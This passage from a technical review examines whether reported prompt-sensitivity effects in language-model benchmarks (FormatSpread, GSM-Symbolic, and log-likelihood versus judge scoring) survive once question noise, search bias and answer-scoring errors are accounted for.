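The accuracies in the paper's examples of single changes all fit a test of 1,000 questions. Some of them, including 0.043, 0.361 and 0.441, could not come from a test of 250 questions, because they are not multiples of 0.004. The shares probably come from the same experiment, and if they do, most of the 5-point changes are genuine. Still, 89% of single changes moved accuracy by less than 5 points under probability ranking.

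The analysis of which features matter did use 250 questions. The researchers ran LLaMA-2-7B on 31 tasks with 500 formats each and grouped the scores by feature. They called two values of a feature "strongly" different if the whiskers of their box plots did not overlap, and "weakly" different if the whiskers overlapped but the boxes, which cover the middle half of the scores, did not. The separator after a descriptor made a strong difference on 22% of tasks and the numbering style on 10%. Capital letters made no strong difference on any task and a weak one on only 3%.

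Noise in individual scores widens the boxes and makes them more likely to overlap, so the strong differences are credible. The test is less informative about capitalization. Changing it raised accuracy from 61.4% to 71.4% in one example, task322. The effect of capitalization may depend on the rest of the format, or be too small for this test to detect.

Noise accounts for more of another result from these runs, the spread of accuracy across the 500 formats. The standard deviation had a median of about 4 points, which Sclar and colleagues consider high. With 250 questions, question noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 1.4 points if two formats disagreed on 10% of the questions, and 3.2 points if they disagreed on half. Subtracting that variance would leave a standard deviation between 2.4 and 3.7 points, so this result holds up in part.

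### The monotonicity test

Sclar and colleagues also tested whether accuracy changes smoothly from one format to the next. They built triples of formats by changing one feature and then making another single change, and called a triple monotonic if accuracy rose both times or fell both times. The test covered 24 tasks with 300 triples each, scored by exact prefix matching on 250 questions. Accuracy was monotonic in 32.4% of the multiple-choice triples and 33.6% of the others.

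Three different numbers have six possible orders, two of which are monotonic, so a random order would be monotonic 33.3% of the time. The researchers conclude that accuracy varies irregularly between neighbouring formats, and that searching for a better format one small change at a time may not work well.

But noise alone would also produce a figure of one third. If format had no effect, the three scores would differ only by chance and their order would be random. So the percentage alone is not enough to distinguish an irregular landscape from a flat one measured with noise.

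The size of the single-feature changes provides some further evidence. Suppose that the effects of different features simply add up. Without noise, the second change would be as likely to continue the direction of the first as to reverse it, and half of the triples would be monotonic. Noise lowers this share, because an accidentally high score in the middle makes the first step look like a rise and the second like a fall. Let A be the standard deviation of the true effect of one change and E that of the noise in one score. If both are normally distributed, the expected share of monotonic triples is

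1/2 − (1/π) × arcsin[E² / (A² + 2E²)]

This gives 45% if the true effects are typically twice as large as the noise and 39% if they are equally large. It falls to 34% only if the true effects are about a quarter as large as the noise. When two formats disagree on 20% of 250 questions, the noise in one score is about 2 points, so reaching 34% would require true effects of only about half a point. Yet under the same scoring rule, 24% of single changes moved accuracy by at least 5 points.

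Some real irregularity is therefore likely. But the calculation is rough, since a few features may have large effects and most almost none. Tied scores and triples that change the same feature twice would also lower the share, so the test doesn't settle the question. Rerunning the same triples on a second set of 250 questions would help separate real irregularity from noise, because only a real pattern of rises and falls would recur.

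The claim that formats are not "inherently good or bad" has a similar weakness. When one format scored below another with LLaMA-2-7B, it also did so with LLaMA-2-13B in 57% of cases, and the highest agreement between any two models was 61%. Chance agreement would be 50%. The ranking of formats may well differ between models, but noise also pushes agreement towards 50% when two formats score almost the same.

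### Searching 320 formats for the best and the worst

Testing hundreds of formats on every question is expensive. For LLaMA-2-70B and GPT-3.5, FormatSpread used 320 formats per task but limited the total number of answers to 40,000, enough for 125 questions per format if divided equally. It allocated the questions by Thompson sampling, which tests promising formats on more questions.

The search starts with a probability distribution for the accuracy of each format, usually centred on the accuracy of the task's original format. In each round, it draws one random value from every distribution and selects the format with the highest draw. It then tests this format on ten new questions and updates the format's distribution. Formats with high or uncertain accuracy therefore receive more questions. After using half the budget, the search looks for the lowest accuracy in the same way and keeps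 the results it already has.

| Model and scoring rule (one example per prompt for LLaMA-2-70B) | Median spread | A quarter of tasks exceed or equal | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-2-70B, probability ranking | 17.1 points | 29.2 points | 87.6 points |
| GPT-3.5, exact prefix matching | 6.4 points | 14.8 points | 56.2 points |

Searching for extremes can inflate the spread, because the highest-scoring format may have received easier questions and the lowest-scoring one harder questions. Even if format had no general effect, the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores among 320 formats would be about 5.8 standard errors. With 125 questions per format, that is about 12 points if any two formats disagreed on 10% of questions, or 24 points if errors were independent and accuracy was 0.7. The bias is worst when all formats are about equally good, since the search then divides its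 budget among many of them and measures none precisely.

Scoring the two selected formats again on all 1,000 questions removes most of this bias. In the example with 10% disagreement, the 12-point gap would affect only the 125 questions used in the search, so it would add about 1.5 points to the final spread. A search that came close to testing every format on every question could add up to 4.1 points. Sclar and colleagues say they used all the data when they compared search methods, but they do not say whether they did so for GPT-3.5 and LLaMA-2-70B. In the comparison of search methods, Thompson sampling with a budget of 51,200 came within 1 point of the true spread, while dividing the budget equally came within 4 points.

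The FormatSpread paper's list of the best and worst formats seems to include accuracies other than the estimates from the search. On task322, GPT-3.5's best format scored 84% and its worst 83%, and two other tasks also had gaps of only one point. On two tasks, LLaMA-2-70B's best and worst formats had the same accuracy to two decimal places. Such small gaps would be surprising if the list contained only the search estimates. Even if two formats disagreed on 2% of questions, the highest and lowest of 320 estimates from 125 questions each would typically differ by about 5 points.

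If the researchers rescored the formats, GPT-3.5's median of 6.4 points is probably larger than chance would produce, though not by much. If they didn't, chance could account for all of it. LLaMA-2-70B's median of 17.1 points is less likely to be due to chance.

Question noise cannot explain GPT-3.5's maximum spread of 56.2 points, but scoring error might. The maximum comes from task214, a two-option task on which GPT-3.5 scored 97% with one format and 41% with another, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing. At least one of the two formats numbered the options with special single-character Roman numerals rather than numerals typed in ordinary letters. If GPT-3.5 replied with an ordinary "i" or "ii", exact prefix matching would mark a correct choice as wrong.

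### Newer models

The surviving result was measured on models from 2023 and earlier, most of them without instruction tuning, using short classification and multiple-choice tasks with solved examples in the prompt. Some of the formats are also unlikely in practice; the researchers acknowledge that few people would use a double colon or "<sep>" as a separator.

Seleznyov, Chaichuk and colleagues (2025), in *When Punctuation Matters*, carried out a close replication with eight open models from 2024. They used the same kinds of format features, 52 tasks, 1,000 questions per task and ten formats, and placed the same two examples in every prompt for a task. They also compared probability ranking with greedy decoding, where the text had to match the correct answer exactly. The standard deviations across formats, averaged over the tasks, were as follows in accuracy points:

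| Model | Probability ranking | Greedy decoding |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 4.5 | 5.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 4.5 | 6.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.0 | 5.5 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B | 4.0 | 6.0 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2.0 | 7.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.0 | 14.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.5 | 16.0 |

On 1,000 questions, question noise alone would produce a standard deviation of 0.7 points if two formats disagreed on 10% of the questions, and up to 1.6 points if the formats' errors were independent. Most of the variation in the smaller models is therefore a real effect of the format. The average standard deviation under probability ranking is 3.3 points, which corresponds to a spread of about 10 points over ten formats and replicates the average spread that Sclar and colleagues found.

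Under probability ranking, the largest model in each family varied least, and Gemma 2 9B's variation of 1.5 points could be mostly question noise. This qualifies the earlier finding that sensitivity persists in larger models. Under greedy decoding, however, the largest models were no more stable than the smaller ones, and Gemma 2 9B varied about ten times as much as under ranking. Most of its apparent sensitivity therefore depends on how Seleznyov and colleagues obtained and scored its answers.

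*A single character can make or break your LLM evals* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) changed only the character that separates the examples in a prompt. Scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test with about 14,000 questions, varied by up to ±23% across the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. The standard error on the full test is less than half a point, so question noise could not explain a change that large. The paper did not find that larger models were more robust, but naming the separator in the prompt did make models more robust. *Semantic Content Determines Algorithmic Performance* (2026), however, found no notable difference between commas, semicolons and vertical bars in lists of items.

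*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026) tested ten instruction-tuned models with 1 to 7.6 billion parameters on other kinds of prompt changes, including reordering and reframing. Larger models did not have smaller spreads, but ten models are too few to rule out a moderate relationship.

*Format Sensitivity Index* (2026) tested five output formats with four instruction-tuned models on seven tasks. It used 140,000 answers, an average of 1,000 for each combination of format, model and task, and padded the prompts to a similar length to keep length from distorting the comparison. Sensitivity differed sharply between models, and differences in accuracy depended strongly on how often the software could parse the answer.

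## GSM-Symbolic: fifty versions of the same maths questions

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) changed the questions themselves in *GSM-Symbolic*, a study from Apple, whereas Sclar and colleagues had changed the layout around a fixed set of questions. They took 100 problems from GSM8K, a widely used test of school maths, and turned each into a template with variables in place of the names and numbers. They filled in each template 50 times to make 50 test sets of 100 questions. They tested 25 models with eight worked examples in the prompt. They used greedy decoding for all but two OpenAI models, which did not allow it.

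Changing only the names in a question is close to a change of wording, but changing the numbers also changes the arithmetic and the correct answer.

The study reports that accuracy varies between the 50 sets, is lower on average than on the original questions, and falls sharply when a problem contains an irrelevant clause. Mirzadeh and colleagues take this as a sign that models imitate solutions from their training data instead of reasoning. The statistical evidence differs greatly between the three findings.

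### Variation between the fifty sets

The best and worst sets were more than 12 points apart for Gemma2-9B and about 15 points apart for Phi-3.5-mini. Mirzadeh and colleagues found this noteworthy because every version of a problem needs the same reasoning steps.

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, replied that accuracy should vary about this much between sets of 100 questions. They treat each answer as an independent trial that succeeds with a probability equal to the model's accuracy, so the number of correct answers follows a binomial distribution. At an accuracy of 0.9, the standard error on 100 questions is 3 points, and chance alone would spread the results of 50 sets over about 4.5 standard errors, or 13.5 points.

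The same calculation for four of the models gives these figures, in percentage points:

| Model | Average accuracy | Reported standard deviation | Binomial standard deviation | Observed gap between best and worst set | Gap expected from binomial variation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 1.9 | 2.2 | about 7 | 9.9 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 82.1 | 3.4 | 3.8 | about 15 | 17.2 |
| Gemma2-9B | 79.1 | 3.0 | 4.1 | over 12 | 18.3 |
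| Llama3-8B-instruct | 74.6 | 2.9 | 4.4 | about 12 | 19.6 |

None of the 25 models exceeds the binomial standard deviation. But the design made it almost impossible for them to do so. All 50 sets use the same 100 templates, so the part of Miller's decomposition that comes from differences in difficulty drops out. If p is the model's accuracy and p_t its probability of solving a random version of template t, the variance of a set's score, for independently drawn versions, is

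[p(1 − p) − Var(p_t)] / 100

The binomial variance, p(1 − p)/100, is therefore an upper limit, which a model reaches only if all templates are equally hard for it. Ivanova and colleagues suspected that the shared templates explained why the observed ranges were narrower than their intervals.

In a revised version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues respond that a model that truly understood a problem would solve every version of it or none. Every p_t would then be 0 or 1, and the formula would give a variance of zero. They concede that their results are not statistically significant under the reply's assumptions, and leave readers to choose between the two views.

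The formula also gives the rate at which correctness changes between two versions of the same template, which is 200 times the variance of the set scores (with scores as fractions). This rate is 23% for Phi-3.5-mini and 7% for GPT-4o. Wang's formula predicts that 15% and 5% of answers would flip between two sampled runs of unchanged questions at these accuracies. Greedy decoding should produce fewer flips than sampling, so the new versions probably did change many answers, but the study did not rerun unchanged questions to confirm this. The gaps of 12 and 15 points are what 100-question sets produce by chance, and they add no evidence beyond the finding that models solve some versions of a problem and fail others.

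When Mirzadeh and colleagues changed only the names, scores varied less than when they changed the numbers, and accuracy on the original questions was close to the middle of the distribution. So the change closest to pure rewording had little effect on average accuracy. Gemma2-9B still failed some renamed problems that it had solved in their original form, which may be an effect of wording on individual questions.

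### The fall from the original questions

Most models scored higher on the 100 original questions than on the new versions. Mirzadeh and colleagues tested this difference by comparing the 50 new scores with the original score, which they treated as exact. For Gemma2-9B, the average of the 50 sets has a standard error of only 0.4 points, so a one-point difference would be significant under this test. But the original score comes from a single set of 100 questions, so its standard error is much larger.

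Ivanova and colleagues allowed for that error with Fisher's exact test, a standard way to compare two proportions. Only four of the 25 models then scored significantly differently on the new versions. Gemma-7b, Mistral-7b-instruct-v0.1 and Phi-2 did worse, and Llama3-8b did better.

The published results for Gemma-7b and Llama3-8b are doubtful. Five base models are listed with exactly the same average and standard deviation on the new questions as their instruction-tuned counterparts, which suggests a copying error. In *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026) reran 20 of the open models. Gemma-7b scored 48.0% on the original questions and 47.7% on the new ones, compared with the published 50.0% and 25.6%. Llama3-8b fell from 55.0% to 47.4%, whereas the published figures show a rise from 61.0% to 74.6%.

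Fisher's test is also too cautious here, because it ignores the shared templates. If the original questions were no easier than the new ones, their score should differ from the average by about as much as the scores on the 50 new sets do. By this standard, six of the 20 models left after excluding the five doubtful base models did significantly better on the original questions, compared with about one expected by chance. On average, these 20 models scored 5.0 points lower on the new questions than on the originals.

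Długosz and colleagues reached a similar result with a regression that gives each template its own difficulty. The fall was significant for eight of their 20 models and averaged 5.3 points across all 20. Nineteen models did worse on the new versions, but these results are not independent, because all the models were tested on the same 100 original questions and many are closely related. When Ivanova and colleagues compared two groups of seven less closely related models, they obtained p-values of 0.047 and 0.078. The fall in the average is therefore probably real, but 100 original questions are too few to establish a 5-point fall for most individual models.

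It is also unclear whether memorised questions explain much of the fall, because the new problems contain larger numbers. In the Apple study's example template, the total number of toys ranges from 100 to 500, compared with 62 in the original problem. Ivanova and colleagues used two models' accuracy at plain addition to estimate how often each would get all three of the template's calculations right. For Phi-3.5-mini, the estimate was 82.1% with the template's numbers and 86.6% with numbers closer to the original. For Llama3-8B-instruct, the difference was less than one percentage point.

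Mirzadeh and colleagues argue that arithmetic errors explain little of the drop in accuracy, because modern models handle numbers of this size well. They found that 98.9% of the equations in Gemma2-9b-it's solutions were correct on GSM8K, and 98.3% on the new questions. But if a solution has four calculations and any error spoils the answer, this difference would account for about 2.3 of the 7.9 points that the model lost.

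Długosz and colleagues confirmed the shift towards larger numbers across the whole dataset. When they controlled for this shift, the fall in accuracy was no longer significant for four of the eight models. The estimated effect was still negative for all four, so larger numbers may explain only part of the fall. Difficulty with arithmetic is clearest in Phi-2, whose accuracy fell by 20 points with the usual prompt but did not fall when the model wrote a short program to do the calculation.

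Changing the prompt had a much larger effect in the same experiments. When the researchers reworded the solutions in the eight worked examples and removed the instruction to think step by step, Llama-3-8B's accuracy on the 5,000 new questions dropped from 47.4% to 16.6%. Question noise cannot explain this 31-point drop, because the questions were the same. However, the model often returned an empty answer, so the drop shows a failure to respond properly to the new format, not necessarily a loss of mathematical ability.

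### Irrelevant clauses

The largest falls came from a separate dataset, in which Mirzadeh and colleagues added a clause meant to have no bearing on the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks kiwis on three days, and "five of them were a bit smaller than average". OpenAI's o1-mini subtracted the five small kiwis and answered 185 instead of 190. GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 94.9% without such clauses to 63.1% with them, and Phi-3-mini's fell from 80.7% to 18.0%.

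These drops are far too large for question noise to explain, and Ivanova and colleagues found them significant for every model. But an added clause changes the content of a problem, so the result is not a wording effect. The result also depends on whether the clauses are irrelevant, since a reader might reasonably wonder why a problem mentions small kiwis.

*Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) tested whether adding irrelevant clauses to the questions lowers the accuracy of GPT-4o and two newer models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. Apple had not released its clauses, so the replication used 945 new ones written by Claude Opus 4.6. With all 945 included, accuracy fell about as much as in the original study. GPT-5.5 then judged only 117 of the clauses to be irrelevant. On the questions with those clauses, accuracy fell by 0 to 2 points, which was indistinguishable from zero.

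A test of 117 questions could miss a fall of a few points, but not one of 30. The selection is a more serious weakness, because a language model may label clauses ambiguous for the same reason that they mislead language models, and filtering would then remove the evidence. A second model that checked the same clauses kept 36% of them instead of 12%, and the fall was still indistinguishable from zero. This makes the result less likely to depend on one model's judgement, but human checks would be better evidence.

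### Variance that falls as accuracy rises

Mirzadeh and colleagues also made the problems harder by adding clauses that affected the answer. Accuracy fell and the variance between sets rose, which they took as a sign that matching a problem to familiar patterns had become harder. Ivanova and colleagues point out a simpler reason for the rise in variance. The binomial variance p(1 − p) is largest at 50% accuracy, so on 100 questions the standard deviation rises from 3 to 5 points as accuracy falls from 90% to 50%, whatever makes the questions harder. Below 50% it should shrink again, as it does for Gemma2b, whose accuracy fell from 24.5% on the easiest problems to 1.5% on the hardest while its standard deviation fell from 3.9 to 1.6 points.

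Some models' scores varied more than their accuracy alone can explain. On the hardest problems, Phi-3.5-mini had an accuracy of 44.8% and a standard deviation of 6.3 points, above the binomial limit of 5.0 for 100 questions. Several other models also exceeded the limit on the harder problems. These sets may have been smaller than the stated 100 questions; with 50, the limit would be 7.0 points. Otherwise, the answers within a set must have depended on one another.

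The same relationship between accuracy and variance complicates a much larger study of rewording. Xie, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Prompt Engineering*, took 12,000 instructions for tasks such as coding and creative writing and had a language model rewrite each one ten times. This gave 132,000 prompts. Another model, Qwen-plus, answered each prompt once, and a third graded the answers from 1 to 100. For each instruction, the researchers calculated the mean and standard deviation (SD) of the 11 scores and fitted a line:

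mean = 93.60 − 1.083 × SD

The line accounts for 70% of the variation in the means. Xie and colleagues call it a scaling law and say that better-performing prompts are also more stable. But each point on their graph represents an instruction with all its rewrites, not a single prompt. The line therefore compares easy tasks with hard ones and cannot show that a better wording of the same task is more stable.

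The formula p(1 − p) applies exactly only to answers that are right or wrong, but a scale that ends at 100 has a similar effect. Answers to an easy task crowd together near the top, and each poor answer both lowers the mean and raises the standard deviation. Suppose five of the 11 answers to every instruction score 93.6 and the other six share a lower score, which differs between instructions. The mean then falls by 1.10 points for every point of standard deviation, almost exactly the published slope. The close match may be a coincidence, but the example shows that a negative slope doesn't require a special link between quality and robustness. The regression by Xie and colleagues uses the standard deviation as its only predictor and doesn't correct for the upper limit.

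Other features of the design inflate the apparent effect of wording. Six of the ten rewrites added irrelevant background, vague conditions or typing errors, so some of them changed more than the wording. The grading model was given all 11 answers together and told to use the full scale and to give different scores even for subtle differences. It would therefore have spread out the scores even if all 11 answers had come from the same prompt. Each prompt was run only once, so the data cannot separate a wording effect from run-to-run noise and variation in the grading.

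A second experiment offers better evidence. Xie and colleagues built a system that rewrites prompts with technical terms and explicit instructions, and compared the results with those of the plain prompts. For code, the mean score rose from 77.2 to 83.2 and the standard deviation fell from 13.0 to 7.7, about as much as the fitted line would predict from the higher mean alone. For creative writing, the standard deviation also fell, from 9.1 to 4.3, but the mean fell too, from 78.9 to 72.6, so crowding near the top of the scale cannot explain the smaller spread. More specific prompts may well make answers more uniform, but they would also do so between repeated runs of a single prompt, so it is not settled whether they make a model less sensitive to wording.

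## Swings produced by the way answers are scored

Hua, Tang and colleagues argue in *Flaw or Artifact?* (EMNLP 2025) that much of the prompt sensitivity in earlier studies arose because the scoring software marked correct answers wrong.

### Three scoring methods and how each can fail

Log-likelihood scoring, the probability ranking used in the FormatSpread experiments, picks the possible answer the model rates most probable, such as one of the letters A to D, without using the model's written reply. Pattern scoring searches the written reply for a fixed form of words. With a language-model judge, a second model receives the question, the correct answer and the reply, and labels whether the reply matches the correct answer.

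Suppose a question asks which gas plants take in for photosynthesis, and the correct option is B, carbon dioxide. The model replies, "A plant takes in carbon dioxide, so I have chosen option B." Each method can mark this correct reply wrong:

- Log-likelihood scoring compares the four letters as the first word of the reply. Since the most likely first word is the "A" of "A plant", the software records option A.
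- A pattern rule that takes the first capital letter standing alone also records option A. A rule that looks for "Answer: B" finds nothing and marks the reply wrong.
- A judge may have only the words "carbon dioxide" as its reference answer, without the list of options. If its instructions also tell it to ignore explanations, it has no way to know that "option B" means carbon dioxide.

### Gemma-2 on ARC-Challenge

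Hua and colleagues tested four open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters and three hosted ones (GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash), all with greedy decoding. Three of the six benchmarks were multiple-choice science tests: ARC-Challenge, OpenbookQA and the much harder GPQA Diamond. The other three, which required written answers, were NarrativeQA (questions about stories), MATH (mathematics problems) and SimpleQA (short factual questions).

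Each benchmark had twelve prompt templates, which changed the text around a question but never the question itself. Eight of the multiple-choice templates labelled the options with letters and four with numbers. Five asked for a particular phrase, such as "The answer is [choice]", while the rest ended with a cue such as "Response:". The researchers scored the open models' multiple-choice answers by log-likelihood, then used a judge model, normally Gemini 2.0 Flash, to assess the written replies.

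Under log-likelihood scoring, Gemma-2-9B's accuracy on ARC-Challenge ranged from 0.25 to 0.90 across the templates, with a standard deviation of 0.28. With the judge, the standard deviation was 0.005. Guessing among four options would give 0.25, and more than one template must have scored close to that. One template at 0.25 and eleven at 0.90 would give a standard deviation of only 0.18, while three at 0.25 and nine at 0.90 would give 0.28. The scorer seems to work for some templates and fail completely for others. For example, software that compared the letters A to D when the prompt numbered the options 1 to 4 would pick an answer more or less at random. The paper does not describe its log-likelihood scoring in enough detail to confirm this.

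The preprint also says, twice, that Gemma-2's accuracy with the judge varied by 0.17 across the templates. That cannot be right if the standard deviation is 0.005. For a given range R over n scores, the standard deviation is smallest when one score lies at each end and all the others lie exactly halfway between them, which gives

SD = R / √(2n)

With twelve templates, the range can be at most 4.9 standard deviations, or about 0.025 when the standard deviation is 0.005. A range of 0.17 would require a standard deviation of at least 0.035. The correct range is probably 0.017, since twelve normally distributed scores with a standard deviation of 0.005 typically span about 0.016.

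The other models also varied little on ARC-Challenge when a judge scored their replies. The table gives their results in percentage points, with standard deviations across the twelve templates:

| Model | Mean accuracy (Gemini as judge) | Standard deviation (Gemini as judge) | Standard deviation (GPT-4o-mini as judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6 | 1.02 | 0.94 |
| Ministral-8B | 83.5 | 1.07 | 1.05 |
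| Qwen2-7B | 85.9 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90.3 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 93.6 | 0.69 | 0.50 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 95.1 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 96.3 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

The paper does not give the number of questions, but the full ARC-Challenge test has 1,172. On a test of that size, if two templates disagreed on 10% of the questions and no template was better overall, the standard deviation would be about 0.65 points. Most values in the table are close to this or below it. The 65-point swing for Gemma-2 is an artifact of the scoring. Llama-3.1 and Ministral may have a real wording effect on average accuracy, but it would be under a point.

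### Judges and careful rules

On MATH, accuracy varied about as little with a rule-based scorer as with the judge, which suggests that stable scoring doesn't require a language model. The rule-based scorer extracts the final answer from a marked box, simplifies it with algebra software and checks whether it equals the correct answer, so 1/2 and 0.5 count as the same.

But MATH was an easier test for the scorer. Its prompts contained worked examples, which can show a model how to mark its final answer, and the text around the questions changed very little between templates. Some of the twelve templates differed only in their examples.

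Examples in the prompt may also explain why the results of Hua and colleagues appear to conflict with those of Seleznyov and colleagues. Hua and colleagues used multiple-choice prompts without examples, while Seleznyov and colleagues included examples in their prompts and found that Gemma 2 9B's accuracy was stable under probability ranking but not when the written reply had to match exactly. The reliability of either scoring method depends on whether the prompt leads the model to answer in the form that the method requires.

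The multiple-choice comparison also switches from scoring the model's probabilities, as log-likelihood scoring does, to judging the model's written reply. The improvement may therefore come from using the reply and not from the judge's flexibility. Earlier work supports this reading. *My Answer is C* (2024) found that scoring instruction-tuned models by the probability of the first token heavily misrepresents what they write and is more sensitive to the format of the prompt. *Look at the Text* (Wang, Hu and colleagues, 2024) found that when written answers and first-token probabilities disagreed, the written answers were more robust to changes in the question. A simple rule that finds the chosen option in the reply might also have removed most of Gemma-2's swing.

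Hua and colleagues also tested two older models. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, using the judge raised mean accuracy from 37.1% to 55.9% and lowered the standard deviation from 14.1 to 1.8 points. For Mistral-7B-Instruct, the standard deviation fell from 3.9 to 1.0 points. They conclude that the variation was always an artifact, rather than a flaw that newer models fixed. This conclusion does not carry over directly to FormatSpread, because most of the models tested there had no instruction tuning and every prompt contained solved examples. But it does make the reversals between scoring methods that Sclar and colleagues found on two of their tasks look less isolated.

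### More runs do not remove a scoring error

Scoring error, unlike sampling noise, is repeatable. A rule that misses "I have chosen option B" once will miss it every time. Running the prompt again under greedy decoding mostly reproduces the same mistake, and averaging many sampled replies gives a precise but wrong estimate of accuracy. Adding questions doesn't remove the error either. On 1,172 questions, the difference between accuracies of 0.25 and 0.90 has a standard error of less than 2 points, so the swing would look significant in any test for question noise.

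To isolate the effect of scoring, researchers can score the same outputs again with another rule. Any change in accuracy then comes from the scoring. In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent* (2026), an audit of cybersecurity tests, a model called Primus-Merged scored 0.3% when its replies had to match the correct answer exactly and 80.0% when they only had to begin with it. On another test, the prompt asked for a severity rating on the last line, but the released software took the last rating found anywhere in the reply. These two rules gave different results for 30.4% of the replies in which at least one of them found a rating.

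*What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* nearly replicates the result of Hua and colleagues on newer models. It tested five small instruction-tuned models on 500 ARC-Challenge questions with greedy decoding, and scored each reply mainly by its first character. Average accuracy was 79.6% over four ordinary prompts and 14.2% with a prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning before the answer. Replies to that prompt tend to begin with a word such as "Let" or "First", which the scorer counted as a wrong answer. Searching the same replies for phrases such as "Final answer: B" raised accuracy to 75.5%, recovering 61 of the 65 lost points.

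They also tried adding "Final answer:" to each reply and making the model generate one more letter. This gave 80.8%, but it goes beyond rescoring because the model gets another chance to answer. The choice of repair mattered most for Qwen-2.5-7B, which scored 71.0% with the search and 89.6% with the extra letter. Some of its replies repeated a letter until they reached the length limit, and the search picked up one of the repeated letters.

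Some of the variation remained. Across the four ordinary prompts, the ten models' spreads on ARC-Challenge ranged from 4.6 to 56.8 points. Chance alone would produce a spread of about 3.7 points for four prompts on 500 questions at an accuracy of 0.8, even with independent errors. The smallest spreads are therefore barely above chance, while the largest are far above it. But these results depend on the first-character scorer. The model with the 56.8-point spread is a version of DeepSeek-R1 trained to reason at length before it answers, and the experiment cut its replies off after 32 tokens, so some of its spread is probably scoring error too.

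The way answers are scored can also produce small reported gains. The first version of *PlotPick* (2026), which describes a tool for reading numbers off scientific charts, reported that a detailed prompt improved accuracy by 1 to 3 points. After the tool's developer corrected the scoring, the detailed prompt was 0.5 points worse than a simple one with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 0.4 points worse with Claude Haiku 4.5. Neither difference was distinguishable from zero, and each prompt was run only once.

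How often extraction fails depends heavily on the model and the test. In *BERT-as-a-Judge* (2026), a pattern rule could not extract an answer from 25.2% of replies from an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on GPQA and 0.1% on ARC-Challenge. The rule failed on 97.6% of ARC-Challenge replies from a 1.7-billion-parameter EuroLLM model. For most models in *ABCD* (2026), about 98% of replies on the ten-option test MMLU-Pro followed the requested format, and the main extraction rules handled them. Scoring error could therefore add little to a large swing in those models.

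*Persona Non Grata* (2026) varied the persona given to a model, the prompt format and the temperature, and counted the replies its software could not parse. There were too few to explain the differences in performance.

An answer can also be missing because the model failed to give one. *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026) asked models to write their answers to mathematics problems in a marked box, and they sometimes left the placeholder word "ANSWER" in it. Changing which box the software read altered accuracy by at most 0.2 points, because these replies almost always contained no other box. No scorer could find an answer in them, so this is a wording effect, though it reflects how well the model understood the instruction, not its ability in mathematics.

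### Lenient judges and shifting probabilities

A judge that accepted every reply would also produce a standard deviation of zero. Low variation is therefore not enough to show that a judge is accurate. Let p be the model's true accuracy, f the probability that the judge accepts a wrong answer, and g the probability that it rejects a right one. The measured accuracy is then

p(1 − g) + (1 − p)f = f + p(1 − f − g)

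If the judge makes these errors equally often under every template, it multiplies each difference between templates by 1 − f − g. With 5% errors of each kind, a true difference of 10 points becomes 9. To shrink a standard deviation of 28 points to 0.5, f and g would have to add up to about 98%, and the judge's verdicts would then be almost unrelated to whether the answers were correct.

The human ratings rule this out. Three students who did not know the study's topic graded 600 of Gemma-2's replies on ARC-Challenge, and Hua and colleagues compared the majority verdict with the judge's. Agreement beyond chance was 0.98, where 1 is perfect. At an accuracy of about 90%, this corresponds to roughly two disagreements in 600 replies. On NarrativeQA, where it is harder to say what counts as a correct answer because the questions are about stories, agreement was much lower, at 0.67, but the students'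 agreement with one another was only slightly higher (0.69).

A judge can also add variation if its errors depend on the template. When Gemini judged its own replies on ARC-Challenge, the scores had a standard deviation of 2.0 points across templates, four times that with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and their mean was 0.8 points lower. A single template on which Gemini rejected about 7 points more of its own answers would produce nearly this pattern. Hua and colleagues describe the two judges' results as consistent, which is true for the other six models. Judges may also respond to the wording of their own instructions, which *JudgeSense* studies.

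Another objection is that changes in log-likelihood are real. When a template moves probability from B to A, the model's predictions have changed, even if it still writes B. POSIX, a sensitivity index that *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) describes, measures the change in likelihood between prompts with the same intent. That makes sense for a system that uses the probabilities directly, for example to sort messages or estimate confidence. But the probability that a reply begins with "B" is not the probability that the model will choose option B, as the reply about photosynthesis shows. A shift in the probability of an opening "B" may reflect only a change in how the model begins its sentence, so it is weak evidence about accuracy for someone who reads the whole reply.

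### Stable accuracy with changing answers

The human study can show whether changes in individual answers cancel out in these stable averages. For each benchmark, the students graded one model's replies to 50 questions under all twelve templates. Gemma-2 answered the multiple-choice questions and GPT-4.1-mini answered the others. Correctness was the same under all twelve templates for 73% of the 300 questions overall, but for only 52% of those from GPQA Diamond.

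These figures also limit how often two templates can differ on whether an answer is correct. Counting pairs as for the ten repeated runs of Atil and colleagues, 17% to 55% of template pairs differ on each question with mixed results. Fleiss's κ, the agreement statistic that Hua and colleagues report, sets another upper limit. For right-or-wrong verdicts, the share of differing pairs equals (1 − κ) × 2p(1 − p), which cannot exceed (1 − κ)/2. Together they give these ranges:

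| Benchmark | Model | Questions with identical correctness under all 12 templates | Questions that flip between two templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | Gemma-2 | 86% | 2–8% |
| OpenbookQA | Gemma-2 | 80% | 3–11% |
| GPQA Diamond | Gemma-2 | 52% | 8–16% |
| NarrativeQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 66% | 6–14% |
| MATH | GPT-4.1-mini | 68% | 5–11% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-4.1-mini | 88% | 2–7% |

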